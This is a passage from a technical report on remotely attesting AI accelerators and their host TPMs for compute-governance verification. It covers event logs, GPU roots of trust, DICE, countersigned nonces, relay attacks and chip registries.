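The fifth check depends on somebody publishing the right hashes. The Trusted Computing Group's format for this is the Reference Integrity Manifest, a signed list of the measurements a device should produce. TianoCore, an open-source firmware project, explains in its *Overview* that the firmware provides evidence through the PCRs and the log, and the manifest provides assertions to compare it with. Standards for reference values are less mature. These values were outside the working group's charter when Birkholz and colleagues wrote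 their architecture, and a later draft listed in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* fills in some of the detail.

The verifier can report its result directly to the relying party, or it can give the result to the server to present where needed. Birkholz and colleagues call the second approach the passport model. A result held by the server should expire quickly, because the server could restart with different software a minute later.

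### Finding one changed driver

Suppose the server has a network card and a storage card, and somebody has altered the storage card's driver. If PCR 2 starts at 0, the earlier toy hash, (10 × old + 7 × measurement) mod 97, gives these values.

| Item | Approved hash | PCR 2 if approved | Actual hash | Actual PCR 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network card driver | 21 | 50 | 21 | 50 |
| Storage card driver | 35 | 66 | 36 | 73 |
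| Separator | 5 | 16 | 5 | 86 |

The TPM signs a quote that covers the value 86. If the owner sends the true log, the verifier replays 21, 36 and 5 and also gets 86, so the log matches the quote. The next check fails because 36 isn't on the approved list. The log entry for 36 shows that the item is a driver from an add-in card, and the path suggests which slot to inspect. The verifier can then ask the card's maker whether 36 belongs to a new release.

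If the owner changes 36 back to 35 in the log, every entry is on the approved list, but the replay gives 16 instead of 86, which shows that the log is false. The list of PCR values, which the verifier can check against pcrDigest, shows that the mismatch is in PCR 2. To identify the altered driver, the verifier can try the hashes of other known versions in each position until a replay gives 86. With two drivers and 50 known versions of each, there are at most 2,500 combinations, which a computer can try in almost no time. If the verifier doesn't have the altered driver's hash, the search fails and the server stays rejected.

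In the true log, the entries up to and including the altered driver are reliable, because approved software took those measurements. Later entries are doubtful, because the altered driver was running by then and could have added its own. The Trusted Computing Group gives a similar warning about boot devices. A log may show that the server tried to boot from one device, failed and moved on to another, but malicious code on the first device could have written the later entries to hide that it had run.

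### When attestation goes wrong without an attack

The most common problem is probably an out-of-date list of reference values. A server's hashes change as soon as it restarts after a firmware update. If the maker publishes the new values three days later, a legitimately updated server will fail the check for three days. In a fleet of 10,000 servers, an update that reached 2% of them early would cause 200 false alarms. Staff may then start to ignore failures, which makes covert cheating easier. It is safer to add the new hashes to the list before anyone installs the update. Hashes of firmware with a known security hole also need to come off the list, because a server running that firmware would otherwise pass the check.

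A verifier that compares only final PCR values needs a reference value for every acceptable combination of components. If five components each have three acceptable versions, there are 3⁵ = 243 acceptable final values, even if the order never changes. With the log, the verifier needs only 15 hashes, one for each version of each component. The order can also change for harmless reasons, such as moving a card to another slot. According to the documentation for Dasharo, another firmware project, boot loaders add their own log entries, so a PCR that doesn't match a reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean the firmware is faulty.

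Components that nobody measured are harder to deal with, because they leave nothing to compare. A boot loader that doesn't record what it loads breaks the chain, and the PCRs will look the same whichever operating system follows. The accelerator's main driver usually loads after the operating system has started, so it appears only if the operating system records it. The firmware inside an add-in card, including an accelerator, may also go unrecorded. The Trusted Computing Group says that the host "should" record it if the card can report its own measurements, and may make this mandatory in future. Recording that someone has opened the server's case is also optional, although it might be more useful to an inspector than most of the hashes.

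Software can also change after the measurement. If an administrator updates a card's firmware while the operating system is running, PCR 2 keeps the old hash until the next restart.

### Why approved software can still misbehave

A successful check supports the conclusion that the machine loaded the reported software. Many uses of attestation need the stronger conclusion that the machine is behaving as claimed, but a machine can load that software and still fail to do so for many reasons.

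An attacker may exploit a flaw in the operating system and change its code in memory. No program hashes that memory again, so the PCRs do not change. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture partly addresses this problem. It can hash programs and other files as the system opens them, and it normally extends PCR 10 with the results. This detects an unapproved program that starts months after boot, but not changes to a program that is already running. It can also produce a log with thousands of entries, each of which needs a reference value.

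Approved software can also be used for prohibited work. A Python interpreter has the same hash whatever script it runs. Suppose a treaty limits the size of AI training runs, and the server in Gdansk loads an approved operating system and an approved training framework. The server could use the same files to train a small permitted model or to do its share of a prohibited run. The two runs would differ in their commands, data and network connections, which need not appear in a boot measurement.

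Knowing what software a server loaded is better evidence of how it behaves when the approved software is small and enforces the rule itself. For example, an operating system might refuse remote logins and run only programs that a regulator has signed. A verifier could infer much more about the server's behaviour from knowing that this system was loaded than from knowing that the server runs a general-purpose Linux, provided that the system has no flaw that lets the owner take control.

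The verifier can also require regular restarts and use the reset count as evidence that they happened. A restart removes malicious code that exists only in memory and gives the verifier new measurements. The owner can break in again the same way, so restarts help most when they also install a fix. Another option is a dynamic root of trust for measurement, a processor feature that starts a new chain of measurements without restarting the whole machine. This reduces how much earlier software the verifier has to trust, but the new chain, like the original, records what the machine loads and can't guarantee what that software does next.

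## Tying the TPM's answer to a particular accelerator

A host TPM's key identifies the TPM and, at best, the motherboard it sits on, so the server in Gdansk can keep giving correct answers after someone removes accelerator A. The verifier lacks a binding, which is evidence that a signed answer comes from one particular accelerator or from a device physically joined to it.

The server can check its slots, but the results are easy to fake. During start-up, its firmware reads a few numbers from each expansion card, including one for the maker and one for the model. None of these numbers is secret, so a programmable card could return those of an NVIDIA GPU, and uncompromised software would then extend a PCR with false information.

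### The cuckoo attack

*Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes the problem for ordinary PCs. Suppose malware has infected Alice's computer, and she sends the computer a nonce to check whether it is clean. The malware forwards the nonce to a second computer, which belongs to the attacker and runs approved software. The TPM in that computer signs a genuine quote, the malware passes it to Alice, and she types her password into the infected machine. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

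Every signature in the attack is valid. The certificate for an endorsement key shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, but not which computer that TPM is in. Parno formalized the problem using six axioms about people, computers and TPMs. The sixth is that if a computer reports that a TPM is installed in it, the TPM is there. Together, the axioms imply that Alice's infected computer is both trusted and untrusted. Parno concluded that the sixth axiom must be dropped and that the verifier needs better evidence than the computer's own report.

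Cutting the network connection doesn't solve the problem. The attacker could extract the private key from the second TPM and include it in the malware, which could then answer without contacting that TPM. Measuring how long the answer took didn't work in 2008 either, because TPMs took at least half a second to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times.

Parno's more promising remedies include a port wired directly to the TPM, a hash of the TPM's key printed on the computer's case, and a certificate from a third party that links the TPM to a particular machine. The port and the printed hash work for Alice because she is at the computer and wants the truth. In Gdansk, the person at the computer is the suspect, who could move the label to another server. The third-party certificate is more useful there, but as Parno points out, the third party still has to find out which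 TPM is in which machine.

The owner in Gdansk can move the accelerator elsewhere and leave the genuine TPM in the right server, without needing a second TPM. To detect this, the verifier needs a key that moves with the accelerator.

### The key inside an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already have such a key. The device identity key and the attestation key belong to a root of trust, a security block on the GPU die. NVIDIA has published little about how the block works, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs much of it from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages on an H100, a Hopper GPU.

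Three small processors inside the GPU share the security work. On Hopper, the Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which then starts the third, SEC2. On some boards, a separate security chip also checks the Foundation Security Processor's firmware. It isn't clear which processor produces the attestation report. According to an NVIDIA talk, the Foundation Security Processor does, but the company's patents describe SEC2 doing it. In the forum post *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user describes the driver requesting signed measurements from the GPU System Processor. The answer hardly matters for binding, since all three processors are inside the GPU, but it matters more to someone looking for flaws in the code that handles the key.

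The GPU communicates with the host through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for requesting a component's certificates and signed measurements. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several network cards and a switch chip that also use SPDM, so a verifier could in principle request the same kind of evidence from much of a server. For components with an external root-of-trust chip, NVIDIA also documents how to send the request through the management controller, a small separate computer in the server. This request includes a nonce and doesn't depend on the host's operating system.

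A check on a Hopper GPU follows the usual challenge-response pattern, and NVIDIA's driver requests the signed measurements over SPDM. The GPU supplies the two certificates for its own keys, and the driver supplies the other three in the chain. The verifier's software replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. The GPU's report contains 64 measurement records and data that identifies the driver and the GPU's firmware. The verifier uses the identifying data to determine which of NVIDIA's reference manifests to download.

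A customer can run these checks locally or leave them to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the service reports whether the nonce matched, whether the certificates are valid, whether the measurements matched, and whether debugging is off, along with the GPU's model and a device identifier. None of the listed results identifies the server or its TPM. One optional entry lists the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs to one another, which might help a verifier work out which GPUs share a switch.

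The verifier should recognise the chip by its identity key rather than its measurements, because the measurements can change without an attack. On some Hopper GPUs, for example, technicians can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by programming fuses. This changes the measurements, and NVIDIA warns that a repaired GPU may then fail attestation under older drivers.

### One result for two devices

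Reporting results from several devices in one document can make the devices look more closely connected than they are. Intel (2026) describes a service that checks a protected virtual machine and up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in one request. In its sample result, two Blackwell GPUs have the same nonce but different device identifiers, so they are separate chips that answered the same challenge. But Intel also says the server with the GPUs can be "local or remote", so passing results for the processor and the GPU don't show that the two are in the same server.

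Encryption creates a closer link. In NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, the GPU and the driver in the protected virtual machine agree on a shared secret over SPDM. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it to protect commands, memory transfers and other traffic. If the virtual machine's report shows that it loaded the approved driver, the verifier has good evidence that this virtual machine is communicating with that GPU. But encrypted traffic can travel through a long cable or a relay, so the link does not show that the GPU is plugged into the same motherboard.

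### Deriving keys in layers

The Trusted Computing Group's Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a standard way to give a chip an identity that also depends on its firmware. It needs very little hardware:

1. At reset, the chip reads a unique secret, *U*, from its fuses. It computes *S*₁ = KDF(*U*, *H*(first firmware)) and locks *U* until the next reset.
2. The first firmware derives a key pair from *S*₁. Before starting the next piece of firmware, it computes *S*₂ = KDF(*S*₁, *H*(next firmware)) and derives that layer's key pair.
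3. It signs a certificate with the next layer's public key and firmware hash, erases *S*₁, and hands over *S*₂.
4. Each later layer does the same for the one after it. The last key signs the reports.

With a secret starting value, the toy hash from the PCR examples, (10 × old + 7 × measurement) mod 97, can show the effect. The two pieces of approved firmware again have measurements 12 and 30.

| Chip and firmware | Fused secret | After first firmware | After second firmware |
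|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator A, approved | 44 | 39 | 18 |
| Accelerator A, first piece altered to 13 | 44 | 46 | 88 |
| Accelerator B, approved | 45 | 49 | 21 |

The DICE calculation is much like extending a PCR, but it starts from a secret instead of a public value, so outsiders can't work out the results and they can serve as keys. The altered firmware on accelerator A gets a different key from the approved firmware, along with a certificate containing its own hash. It can't calculate the approved firmware's key because the chip locked *U* before the firmware ran. But *U* is as sensitive as a TPM's seeds, because an attacker who reads it out of the fuses can calculate every key for any firmware.

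Hopper GPUs use a similar method, deriving the attestation key from a fused secret and firmware measurements. BlueField-3, an NVIDIA network processor, supports DICE itself. According to NVIDIA, its certificate chain has six levels. Three certificates come with the device's software image, and the factory adds the fourth. The device generates the other two at each boot, and the last certificate's key signs the SPDM measurements. BlueField-3 also has slots for customers' own certificate chains. A similar slot on an accelerator might suit a government that doesn't want to depend on NVIDIA's certificates, though the government would still have to trust the hardware that holds the keys.

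Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that uses DICE. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched the project in 2022 so that chip designers could build the same block into processors, GPUs and other accelerators. Anyone can read the design and look for mistakes, which is an advantage over NVIDIA's undocumented processors. But a rival government would also need evidence that the factory built the published design and kept no copies of the secrets, and the source code can't provide that.

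### A security chip beside the accelerator

A company can also put the root of trust in a separate security chip, such as the Titan chip Google fits to servers and peripherals in its data centres. On a server, Titan checks the boot firmware before the main processor runs it. Google gives each Titan its own key material during manufacture and records it in a registry, so it can later recognise the machine. This works well for Google's own TPU servers, because the same company designs the hardware, runs the data centre and checks the attestations. Google has published much less about how a TPU proves to a nearby Titan that it is the right TPU, which a verifier who distrusts the data centre's owner would need to know.

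*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes ITX, a set of security extensions for Graphcore's accelerator, the IPU. The prototype development board has two IPUs and a separate root-of-trust chip, which generates its own secret at the end of manufacturing and gives the device its identity. This chip also signs reports about the IPUs, so its connection to them matters. Unlike NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, ITX doesn't need a trusted processor in the host. The extensions use less than 1% of the IPU's area and slow training by less than 5%.

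The root-of-trust chip reaches the IPUs through a microcontroller and wires on the board, and it has to trust both. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the prototype open to physical attack. An attacker might cut the wires and connect a circuit that imitates an approved IPU. The root-of-trust chip would then sign a false report, even though its key stayed secret. Vaswani and colleagues recommend moving the root of trust onto the IPU die in later generations.

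### Accelerators without a secret

Many older accelerators have no attestation key that a verifier can use. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) does without one and checks an A100, the main NVIDIA data-centre GPU before Hopper, purely by its speed.

A trusted program in a protected area of the host's processor sends the GPU a random challenge. The GPU runs a function that computes a checksum over its own code, using every core and as many registers as possible. The function is so tightly optimised that it should leave no spare capacity for malicious code. If an attacker inserts even one extra instruction, the checksum should be wrong or late.

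In the main test, the function took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. After they added one instruction that does nothing, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds over the limit. In the full design, the function changes its own code as it runs to prevent certain attacks, but the tested version did not. Adding that feature reduced the GPU to 75% of its peak speed, leaving spare capacity that an attacker could use. The researchers could restore full speed, but the host then needed between 8 and 39 minutes to check each result.

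SAGE was meant to show that a GPU runs the right code, but it can't identify the GPU, so another A100 at the same clock speed would pass. It also assumes that the verifier knows the exact hardware and that the attacker has no faster GPU to help. An owner in 2026 could well have a newer GPU that computes the checksum sooner and waits before replying. SAGE leaves no key to steal, but only because it doesn't prove the GPU's identity, which would require a key.

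### Four ways to arrange the keys

A designer who wants the verifier in Gdansk to recognise accelerator A has four main options.

| Design | What a valid answer shows | What the owner can still swap or move | Cost | Use with existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host TPM alone | A registered TPM answered, and its server recorded certain software | The accelerator | Very low, since many servers have a TPM | Yes, with any accelerator |
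| Host TPM countersigns the accelerator's report | The accelerator's key and the TPM's key both took part in one challenge | The server around the accelerator, if messages can still reach the TPM | Mostly software and registration | Only accelerators that sign reports, such as Hopper and Blackwell GPUs |
| TPM-class module on the accelerator's board or package | The module answered, and reported on the chip it is connected to | The accelerator chip, if the owner can imitate it to the module | A few dollars for the module, plus new boards and a secure connection | Needs new boards or a difficult retrofit |
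| On-die root of trust, no TPM | The accelerator's own key signed the report | The whole server and its location | Chip design, factory provisioning and a certificate service | Only chips that already have one |

All four assume that nobody has copied a key or forced a root of trust to sign false reports.

A host TPM used alone protects its key very well, but that key identifies the TPM and not the accelerator, even if the verifier's register lists it as "accelerator A's key". The design can still be useful against careless owners. It might also be enough where inspectors visit often, since they can check the accelerator themselves and use the TPM to look for software changes between visits.

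A module on the accelerator's board is the only one of the four designs in which a TPM could hold the accelerator's identity key. The key moves with the board, which is much better than having a TPM on the motherboard. But the chip and the module are separate parts, so a skilled technician could remove the accelerator chip or tap the wires. Putting both parts in one package makes both attacks harder. The accelerator could also prove itself to the module with a secret of its own, but it would need somewhere to store that secret, such as its fuses. Storing it there would give the accelerator the beginnings of an on-die root of trust, so the separate module would add less.

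An on-die root of trust is the best way to identify the chip, because replacing the chip also replaces the key. Its main weakness is that it may resist physical attack less well than a good discrete TPM, since security is a small part of what an accelerator's designers have to get right. NVIDIA's threat model, for instance, covers attackers who remove GPUs from a server but not those who open the package and probe the chip.

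A host TPM doesn't protect the accelerator's on-die key, but it can add evidence about the host. Whether that justifies the extra complexity depends on how much the verifier can learn by combining that evidence with the accelerator's attestation.

### A shared nonce, message by message

Suppose the verifier has registered accelerator A, a Hopper GPU, together with T, the host's TPM. Their private keys are *sk*_A and *sk*_T. The countersigned design could work like this.

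1. **Verifier to host.** The verifier sends a fresh 32-byte nonce *N* and the list of PCRs it wants.
2. **Host to accelerator A.** The host's driver requests signed measurements over SPDM and includes *N*.
3. **Accelerator A to host.** The GPU returns a report *R* with *N* and its firmware measurements, and the signature *s*_A = Sign(*sk*_A, *R*).
4. **Host to T.** The host computes *h* = *H*(*N* ‖ *R* ‖ *s*_A) and requests a quote with *h* in the field that normally holds the nonce.
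5. **T to host.** The TPM returns a quote *Q* with *h* and the PCR digest, and the signature *s*_T = Sign(*sk*_T, *Q*).
6. **Host to verifier.** The host sends both statements, both signatures, the GPU's certificates and the event log.

The verifier checks the two signatures and makes sure the keys belong to a registered pair. It looks for *N* in *R*, recomputes *h*, and compares the result with the value in *Q*. Finally, it compares the firmware hashes and the event log with its approved lists.

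Because the TPM's quote includes *h*, its signature covers the exact GPU report *R*, and the host must have had *R* before requesting the quote. If someone later replaces *R* with a report from accelerator B, the hash no longer matches. Putting *N* in both statements and leaving out *h* would be simpler, and both would still be fresh, but the quote would not be tied to a particular GPU report.

Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) propose the same technique for a different kind of evidence in *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile*. The document is an individual Internet-Draft with no formal standing as a standard. It began as a proposal for verifiable geofencing, or checking that a machine stays inside an approved area. The host hashes seven items together, including the nonce, the time, the hash of a program and a commitment to location data. The TPM then signs a quote that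 includes this hash. The verifier recomputes the hash and rejects the evidence if any item has changed.

The hash shows that the items went into the quote together, but not that they are true. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that "a TPM can faithfully seal whatever data the sensor provides", including false satellite signals. The same applies to a GPU report. T cannot determine what *h* represents or check whether accelerator A is in the next slot or in another country.

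This determines what the design catches.

| What the owner does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces accelerator A with B, an identical model | Caught | B has a different identity key |
| Sends yesterday's report from A | Caught | The report contains the wrong nonce |
| Combines A's report with a quote from another server | Caught | The other TPM's key isn't paired with A |
| Loads unapproved firmware on A | Caught | The measurement in *R* is not on the approved list |
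| Moves A to Kaliningrad and forwards messages 2 and 3 | Missed if the host can hide the forwarding | Both registered keys still answer the right challenge |
| Moves T to another motherboard with the same software | Missed | The key is the same and the PCRs can be too |
| Copies *sk*_A and imitates the GPU | Missed if the host can hide the imitation | The copied key produces valid signatures |

Accelerator A's own report would expose the first, second and fourth tricks even without the TPM. The TPM adds the check on the pairing and a record of the host's software, so in the Kaliningrad case the TPM helps only if that record reveals the forwarding.

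Suppose the approved host software requests reports only from GPUs in its own slots and can't forward the request over a network. The owner could then load different software, which should change the PCRs, exploit a flaw in the approved software, or attack the hardware. In a hardware attack, a card in accelerator A's old slot could imitate a GPU, send the SPDM request to Kaliningrad and return the genuine report. The host software would be unmodified and the PCRs correct. This is Parno's cuckoo attack with an accelerator in place of the TPM. Building the card would take some skill, but the owner wouldn't need to extract a key from either chip.

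The countersignature therefore makes cheating harder for an owner who can only change software, especially if the approved system is small and locked down. It adds little against an owner who can build hardware, unless something else shows that the GPU is close to the TPM. A timed challenge or a physical seal might do this.

### Using a data centre's TPMs to locate a virtual machine

Combining a TPM with another root of trust works better when someone trustworthy controls the building. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach, which it calls Data Center Execution Assurance, to show where a protected virtual machine is running. It covers ordinary processors, not accelerators, but the binding problem is almost the same.

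A protected virtual machine's report can show that the machine runs certain code on a genuine Intel processor, but not whether that processor is in a guarded data centre or in the operator's garage, where the operator could attach probes to the memory. To hide that the machine is in the garage, the operator might forward any TPM requests to an honest server in the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match proxy attack.

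Their defence for a rented server builds a chain from the physical TPM to the virtual machine.

1. The cloud company certifies the endorsement key of the server's physical TPM, so the key identifies a machine in its data centre.
2. As the server starts, a dynamic root of trust measures the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, and the virtual TPM. It extends PCRs 17 and 18 of the physical TPM with the results.
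3. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while those PCRs hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half.
4. The protected virtual machine puts the same hash in its own report, which the processor's attestation system signs.
5. The verifier compares the hashes, checks the nonce and the certificates, and makes sure that the virtual TPM's PCRs match the measurements in the virtual machine's report.

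If the operator substitutes a quote from another server, the key that signed it won't match the hash in the virtual machine's report. If the operator changes the hypervisor or the virtual TPM, PCRs 17 and 18 change and the attestation key stops working.

Identical servers can have identical PCRs, so Rezabek and colleagues use the physical TPM's certificate to identify the machine. They say the matching measurements then show that the virtual machine is running on it. This seems to hold only if the approved software never signs for a virtual machine on another server, because an identical server would have the same measurements.

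The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel processors and found the extra delay acceptable. AMD's equivalent lacked the registers that the method needs for measurements after launch. They also prove formally that the protocol ties the virtual machine to its location even if the attacker controls all the host's software. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the processor, the TPM or the server, and that the cloud company issues honest certificates. They argue that the company can be trusted because attacking its own customers' machines would probably cost it more in lost business than it could gain.

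A data centre operator who rents out accelerators may fit that description. The verifier could extend the chain by having the protected virtual machine request the GPU's report and include the hash of that report in its own report. A customer would then have evidence about the GPU, the virtual machine, the host software and the building, and the operator's staff would have little reason to install a fake GPU.

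In Gdansk the owner controls the building, so the central assumption fails. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted outside authority could certify machines on private premises if they were kept in tamper-evident enclosures that record intrusions. For accelerator A, an inspector could check the GPU and the host TPM, register their keys as a pair, and seal both chips in one case. The signatures would show that both keys are still in use, and the seal would be the evidence that the chips are still together. That evidence is only as good as the seal and as recent as the last inspection, unless a sensor in the case can report an intrusion in a way the owner can't suppress.

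## Creating, registering and replacing device keys

Both keys already exist when an inspector in Gdansk registers accelerator A and the host TPM as a pair. Accelerator A's key was probably created when the chip was manufactured, months earlier and on another continent, and anyone who kept a copy can impersonate the chip. The keys also have to keep working after the inspection. The server will need repairs, the owner may sell it, and somebody may find a weakness in the algorithm before the chip wears out.

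### Who could have kept a copy

A device can generate its first secret with its own random number generator, or the factory can inject one, as TPM makers may do with the endorsement seed. A factory that injects secrets can check the quality of its random numbers, but anyone who runs the equipment or has broken into it could keep a copy of the secrets. A careful factory generates them inside a sealed security module and deletes each one after use. Auditors can watch this process, but they can't rule out a copy made before they arrived.

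Only the SEC2 processor can read the identity key in an NVIDIA GPU's fuses, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Testing the finished chip won't show whether a fused key came from the chip's own generator or from factory equipment.

If the device generates its own secret, nobody else needs to see it, but its security then depends on how well the device generates it. For example, if a chip started its random number generator from the clock time in seconds, its keys would look random, but an attacker who knew the year of manufacture could try all of the roughly 31.5 million starting values on a laptop. On-device generation has failed in practice, most famously in the ROCA flaw, which let outsiders compute some RSA private keys from the matching public keys. A dishonest designer could also build in such a weakness on purpose.

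Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, partly solves this problem. Besides the factory's secret *U*, it has fuses for a random number *E* that someone can add after delivery. The chip derives another identity key from both, so a factory that kept *U* can't calculate that key without *E*. If one state controls the factory and the data centre, its rival's inspector could supply *E*, so that neither side would know both *U* and *E*.

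### What the maker certifies

A TPM's maker signs an endorsement certificate, which contains the public half of the endorsement key (EK) and the TPM's manufacturer, model and version. The TPM usually stores this certificate in its permanent memory. The factory has to protect its certification system as carefully as its secrets. An employee who got that system to certify a key from a laptop would create a software-only TPM whose certificate would pass every check.

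The server's maker can add a platform certificate, which links the endorsement certificate to the motherboard's serial number and a list of parts. The verifier can use it to check which motherboard the TPM was on when the server left the factory.

### Enrolling an attestation key

The TPM's designers normally restrict an EK to decryption, partly for privacy, so the TPM can't use it to sign a statement that a certain attestation key is its own. Instead, the registrar, the office that keeps the register of keys, uses a process called credential activation, in which it sends a secret that only the right TPM can decrypt.

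1. The host sends the registrar the endorsement certificate and the AK's public area, which contains its public key and its attributes.
2. The registrar checks the certificate up to the TPM maker's root. It makes sure that fixedTPM, fixedParent, sensitiveDataOrigin and restricted are all set, and computes the AK's *name*, the hash of the public area.
3. The registrar picks a random secret *c* and a random seed *r*. It encrypts *r* with the EK's public half. From *r* it derives *K*₁ = KDF(*r*, "STORAGE", *name*) and *K*₂ = KDF(*r*, "INTEGRITY"), encrypts *c* with *K*₁, and uses *K*₂ to compute a check value over the result and the name. The command TPM2_MakeCredential does all of this, but it needs no private key, so ordinary software can do it too.
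4. The host passes the package to its TPM with TPM2_ActivateCredential and the handles of the AK and the EK.
5. The TPM decrypts *r* with the EK's private half. It takes the name from the AK that is actually loaded, derives the same two keys and tests the check value. If the test succeeds, it decrypts *c* and returns it.
6. The host sends *c* back. If it is correct, the registrar enters the AK in the register or issues a certificate for it.

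The toy hash from earlier, (10 × *r* + 7 × *name*) mod 97, shows how the recovered value depends on the name. If *r* is 44, the AK's name is 12 and *c* is 50, the hash is 39. The registrar sends 50 + 39 = 89, and the TPM subtracts 39 to recover 50. If the loaded key's name were 13, the hash would be 46 and the TPM would get 43 instead. A real TPM would detect that the check value was wrong and return nothing.

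Suppose the owner in Gdansk generates an AK on a laptop and writes all four flags into its public area. A TPM will load that public area without the private half, but TPM2_ActivateCredential fails unless both are loaded, and a TPM won't load a private key from outside with fixedTPM set. If the owner clears the flag so that the key will load, the key's name changes and the check value no longer matches. Using a different TPM doesn't help, because it can't decrypt *r*. A correct *c* therefore shows that the AK and the certified EK are in the same TPM, provided the TPM follows the standard and nobody has extracted the EK. It doesn't show which server that TPM is in, so Parno's cuckoo attack still works.

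Accelerator A is easier to enrol because its identity key can sign. The registrar sends a nonce, checks the signed report and its certificates, and records the identity key. Recording the attestation key would be a mistake on a Hopper GPU, which makes a new one at every boot.

### The register

IAPS suggests that a chip registry might hold each chip's unique identifier, buyer, and location or country. To support attestation, the registry would also need to hold the chips' device keys.

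| Entry | Example for accelerator A | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | A-204417 | The chip's manufacturer |
| Chip's public key | A 32-byte hash of the identity key | The manufacturer's certificate and a fresh challenge |
| Host TPM | A hash of its endorsement certificate | Credential activation |
| Owner | The company in Gdansk | A transfer signed by seller and buyer |
| Site | Gdansk, hall 2 | The owner, then an inspector or a timed challenge |
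| Status | In service | The registrar |

The public key matters more than the serial number, which anyone can print on a label. IAPS compares registering chips to the registers that keep stolen phones off mobile networks. Those registers rely on an identification number that the phone transmits, and thieves have long known how to change it. Changing a chip's serial number wouldn't help a smuggler, because the chip also has to sign with the private key that matches its registered public key.

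Some errors show up in the register without any challenge. Two chips should never have the same public key, and the TPM in a server built for eight accelerators shouldn't be paired with nine. To stop a bribed clerk from changing earlier entries, each new entry could include a hash of the one before, as in a PCR, and several parties could hold copies of the register.

IAPS expects that combining a registry with location checks will make large-scale spoofing impractical for most non-state adversaries. That depends on the registry being complete, because the verifier never challenges an unregistered chip. The manufacturer should therefore register every chip before shipping it.

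### Sales, repairs and scrap

When the owner sells accelerator A, its identity key stays the same. The seller and buyer sign the transfer, and the registrar sends a new challenge once the chip is in its new server. If the sale includes the host, the buyer will probably clear the host's TPM. That destroys the AK if it was under the storage seed but leaves the EK, so the registrar can use the same EK certificate to enrol a new AK.

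A new motherboard usually comes with a new TPM. The accelerator and the new TPM should answer a shared nonce before the registrar changes the pairing. But an owner could use the same procedure to hide a move by reporting a broken motherboard, sending the accelerator to Kaliningrad and registering it with a TPM there. The registrar can at least compare the number of reported replacements with the expected failure rate. If 2% of motherboards fail each year, a company with 1,000 servers should report about 20 replacements a year, and 150 would justify a visit. Repairing the accelerator itself can change its measurements, so the workshop should report what it did.

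The biggest gap arises when a chip is scrapped, because revoking its key stops the verifier from accepting its signatures but doesn't stop the chip from computing. An owner could declare accelerator A dead, collect a replacement and run A somewhere else, and the verifier would have no reason to challenge it again. A chip should therefore be registered as scrapped only after a trusted inspector has seen it destroyed. If the chip still works, the inspector can confirm its identity by having it sign a final nonce on their own test bench, then crush it. A dead chip can't sign, so the inspector has to identify it by the markings on its package, which are easier to fake.

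### The privacy cost of a permanent identifier

A key that never changes lets anyone who sees it track the device. Two cloud customers could compare reports and find out they had used the same GPU. Someone with access to the whole register could work out how many accelerators a company has and when it moves them. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that careless designs could expand government surveillance and that companies may worry about their trade secrets.

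A simple improvement is to enrol a separate AK for each verifier. The registrar checks the EK, then issues each AK a certificate that doesn't mention the EK. Verifiers can no longer compare keys to tell whether they are dealing with the same TPM, but the registrar still knows which AKs belong to it.

Direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which the TPM standard has supported since version 1.2, removes even that link. The TPM creates a secret number *f*. An issuer checks the EK once and signs a credential for *f* without learning *f*. The TPM can then give any verifier a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that it has a valid credential.

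The verifier can also ask for a pseudonym by choosing a label *B*. The TPM returns *H*(*B*) raised to the power *f*, in a type of arithmetic where nobody can feasibly work backwards to *f*. In a toy version that uses remainders after division by 23, with *H*("January") = 4 and *H*("February") = 9, a TPM with *f* = 3 returns 18 in January and 16 in February, while a TPM with *f* = 5 returns 12 and 8. An inspector who sees two different pseudonyms each month knows that there are two TPMs, but with realistic numbers can't tell which January pseudonym belongs with which February one.

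This would suit a cloud customer, who only needs to know that the hardware is genuine and up to date. It is much less useful for catching smugglers, because the regulator needs to know whether accelerator A in particular is still in Gdansk. DAA also makes it harder to exclude a stolen key. If somebody publishes *f*, verifiers can calculate its pseudonym and reject it. If the thief keeps *f* secret, a verifier can block only the pseudonym it has seen, and that block stops working when the label changes. A DAA proof from a host TPM is about the TPM, so an accelerator would need its own version.

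### Revocation and recovery

A manufacturer revokes a certificate by adding its serial number to a signed list or by changing the status that an online service reports for it. It can revoke the certificate of a single device, or one higher in the chain to cover a whole model. The verifier should fetch the revocation data itself, because the device's owner could supply an old copy. Rival governments may also want their own list, since a manufacturer under political pressure could revoke legitimate devices.

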